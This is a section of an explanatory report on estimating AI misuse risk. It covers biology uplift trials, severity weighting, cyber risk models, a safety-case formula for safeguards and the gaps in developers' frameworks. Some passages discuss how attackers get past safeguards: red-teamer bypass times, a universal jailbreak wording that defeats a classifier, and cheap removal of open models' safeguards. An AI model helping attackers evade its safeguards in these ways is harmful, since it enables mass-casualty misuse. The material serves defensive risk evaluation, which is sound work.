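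Bad advice from the models seems to explain part of the participants' failure in the lab, although some people took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations from the DNA task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, not 21%, though the 29 may have been the more careful participants anyway. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

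Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The table shows both trials alongside earlier ones listed in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*.

| Task | Uplift ratio | Statistically significant? |
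|---|---|---|
| Biology problems on a screen (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 | Yes |
| Drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon, with Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| The same task with Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| Research tasks for creating a biological threat (OpenAI, 100 people) | 1.15 | No |
| Planning a bioweapons attack (15 teams) | 0.94 | No |
| Three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 | No |

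The trials used different models and scoring, so the order of the rows does not rank the dangers. But a developer that relied only on screen tasks could greatly overestimate how far a novice would get in a laboratory, while relying only on the laboratory trial could lead it to underestimate a newer model.

### Putting weights on severity

An uplift trial measures how far people get, but someone still has to decide how much each outcome matters. Most severity scales start with named levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and that NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability.

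Multiplying likelihood and severity ratings can rank harms in the wrong order. On scales from 1 to 5, a harm rated 3 for both scores 9, while a very unlikely catastrophe, rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, scores 5. But if each step on both scales represents a tenfold increase, the two have the same expected damage.

Companies usually set the levels themselves, and they disagree. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. xAI's definition also implicitly equates one death with about $10 million in damage, while OpenAI's equates one death or grave injury with roughly $100 million.

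The choice of weights can decide which of two models looks safer. In this invented example, both models face the same 10,000 requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures (weight 1) | 40 | 100 |
| Serious failures (weight 10) | 5 | 8 |
| Grave failures | 2 | 1 |
| Score if a grave failure has weight 10 | 110 | 190 |
| Score if it has weight 90 | 270 | 270 |
| Score if it has weight 1,000 | 2,090 | 1,180 |

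Lower scores are better. Model B is safer than Model A only if one grave failure counts for more than 90 minor ones. Nobody can say exactly how many insults do as much harm as one usable answer about a nerve agent, but most people would probably put the number well above 90.

Weighting accounts for severity, which the share of cases caught ignores, but a high weight makes the score depend mostly on the events for which there is least data. At a weight of 1,000, two grave failures contribute 2,000 of Model A's 2,090 points. Two observed failures are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.2, so Model A's score could be anywhere from about 330 to 7,300. A difference between two grave failures and one could easily be due to chance. A developer can at least publish the unweighted counts and the weight at which the ranking reverses, so readers can apply their own judgement.

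### Risk models

A risk model replaces the abstract weight with an estimate of what happens in the world. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each has the same basic form:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

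To estimate the chance of success, they divide an attack into steps that must all succeed, such as getting into a network and moving through it. They first estimate each factor for attackers without AI, using past attacks and expert advice. Then they ask how each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts answered these questions for one scenario, in two rounds separated by a discussion. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. A simulation then draws values from the range each expert gave and combines them into a distribution of total harm.

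In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. Because the four factors are multiplied together, the harm would roughly double if AI raised each one by only 20% (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The simulated experts tended to predict less uplift in those quantities than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

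These models also assume that attackers have full access to a system's dangerous abilities, either because they bypassed its safeguards or because they use a modified open model. The estimates therefore cover the potential harm if safeguards fail, but not how much the safeguards help.

### A safety case for safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a safety case could include safeguards in an estimate of harm. Its hypothetical developer wants to show that an assistant's contribution to a large-scale harm stays below a set limit. Experts write a list of harmful requests, and red-teamers record how long it takes to get each one answered. If the safeguards would have banned a red-teamer's account, the developer adds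 the time needed to get a new one.

The risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is simply the average chance of success. Safeguards enter the formula as lost time:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

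An attacker who needs r answers and could get Q a month from an unguarded model would take r/Q months. Getting around safeguards adds a time E(r) before the attacker reaches the same chance of success. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose that safeguards double the time an attacker needs, and that the chance of success grows with the square of the time spent.

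| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success, no assistant | Success, unguarded assistant | Success, guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0.004% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.036% | 0.18% | 0.045% |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.576% | 2.88% | 0.72% |
| Average | | 0.071% | 0.354% | 0.089% |

With ten attempts a year and 100,000 deaths per success, the expected number of deaths is 708 a year without an assistant, 3,540 with an unguarded one and 885 with a guarded one. The safeguards reduce the uplift by about 94%, from 2,832 extra deaths a year to 177. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

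| Input | Range tried | Expected extra deaths a year with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per success | 1,000 to 10 million | 2 to 17,700 |
| Attempts a year | 1 to 100 | 18 to 1,770 |
| Time needed because of safeguards | 3 times to 1.5 times as long | 0 to 865 |
| Share of attackers who persist for a year | 1% to 20% | 48 to 320 |

Deaths per success contributes the most uncertainty because it has the widest range, and no test of the model can narrow that range. But deaths per success and the number of attempts multiply the risk equally with and without safeguards, so they don't affect the estimate that safeguards remove 94% of the uplift. A developer can therefore estimate that share much more confidently than the number of deaths, but it can't conclude from the share alone that the remaining risk is acceptable.

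In this example, the 10% of attackers who persist for a year account for 81% of the risk. An afternoon of red-teaming would reveal little about them. Clymer and colleagues recommend letting red-teamers search for months, including after release.

The formula also shows how much a classifier's recall slows an attacker. If recall is 95%, close to what OpenAI reported for its biology safeguards, and every attempt has the same independent chance, an attacker will be blocked 19 times on average before getting an answer. At 99%, the average rises to 99 times, so evasion takes about five times as long. However, an attacker who finds a wording that always works only has to find it once, and E(r) then stops growing. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a discovery with example figures, and the risk took three months to pass the limit. A developer that could respond within a month would have time to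 repair the safeguards or restrict access, but not if the attack took only days.

The safety case covers only novices with less than $30,000 and assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed. Guerra raises the possibility that a model could motivate someone to cause harm, which would increase that number. The developer also has to claim that no other important route to the harm exists. If that claim is wrong because nobody looked for another route, the formula's estimate will look reassuring but leave out the harm from that route.

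Guerra's team found that several open models had abilities comparable to those of leading models, and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. If an attacker can get the same help from one of them, guarding a commercial assistant prevents much less harm than a comparison with using no AI suggests.

### What developers publish

Developers' safety frameworks contain almost none of these estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, assessed twelve of them on 65 criteria and gave overall scores from 8% to 34%. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, or stated the risk it would accept as a combination of the two. OpenAI and xAI define a severe outcome in numbers, but neither says how likely it may be before the company has to act.

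The frameworks are equally vague about safeguards. None sets a measurable standard, such as an attack success rate below 1%, so an outsider has no promised level of protection to enter into Clymer and colleagues' formula.

The assessment covers only what companies promised in these documents, and the companies may make better estimates in private. Its scores for Anthropic predate the company's rewritten policy of February 2026. The assessors work for SaferAI, which also led the cyber risk models and helped write one of the twelve frameworks, so they have an interest in the quantitative approach they recommend. But they publish the quotations behind every score, so readers can check whether the quoted passages contain a number.

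### Cost, ethics and false precision

Trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when newer models were already available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift and running a new trial only when the prediction is worrying. This would save money, but there are few past trials, and the gap between screen and laboratory results suggests that benchmarks could predict uplift poorly.

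Realistic trials may also teach dangerous skills or produce results that help attackers. Hong and colleagues used a substitute virus, obtained approval from an ethics board and asked biosecurity and national security experts whether publication was safe. These precautions seem reasonable for novices learning common techniques, but they would not justify a trial of experts working with a real pathogen. The most dangerous combination of user and task will therefore probably remain untested.

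A sharper criticism is that risk models turn guesses into precise-looking numbers. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also warn that the model may raise false alarms if developers choose a cautious value for every input. Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts see where they disagree. This is a good reason to publish the inputs and their ranges, though it doesn't make a single total trustworthy. A company that decides without a model still makes assumptions about attackers and damage, but outsiders can't examine them.

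Diffuse harms are harder to model because the formulas need an attempt, a success and a damage figure. A gradual loss of trust or a slight bias in millions of answers has no single event to count. Murray and colleagues measure only economic damage, for simplicity, although they recognise that cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm. Developers who put all their effort into such models could neglect diffuse harms, just as simpler tests miss rare ones.

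Controlled trials can help because they compare group averages, so they can detect harm without having to identify a single harmful event. Researchers have used them to study AI's effect on political persuasion. But small effects require very large trials. If 5% of people hold a false belief and a chatbot raises that to 5.1%, it would mislead an extra 100,000 people in a population of 100 million. Detecting that change reliably would take about 750,000 people in each group. A large developer has enough users to run such a trial by comparing two versions of its model, though it would need their consent and a way to measure their beliefs. It would still lack a control group that uses no AI.
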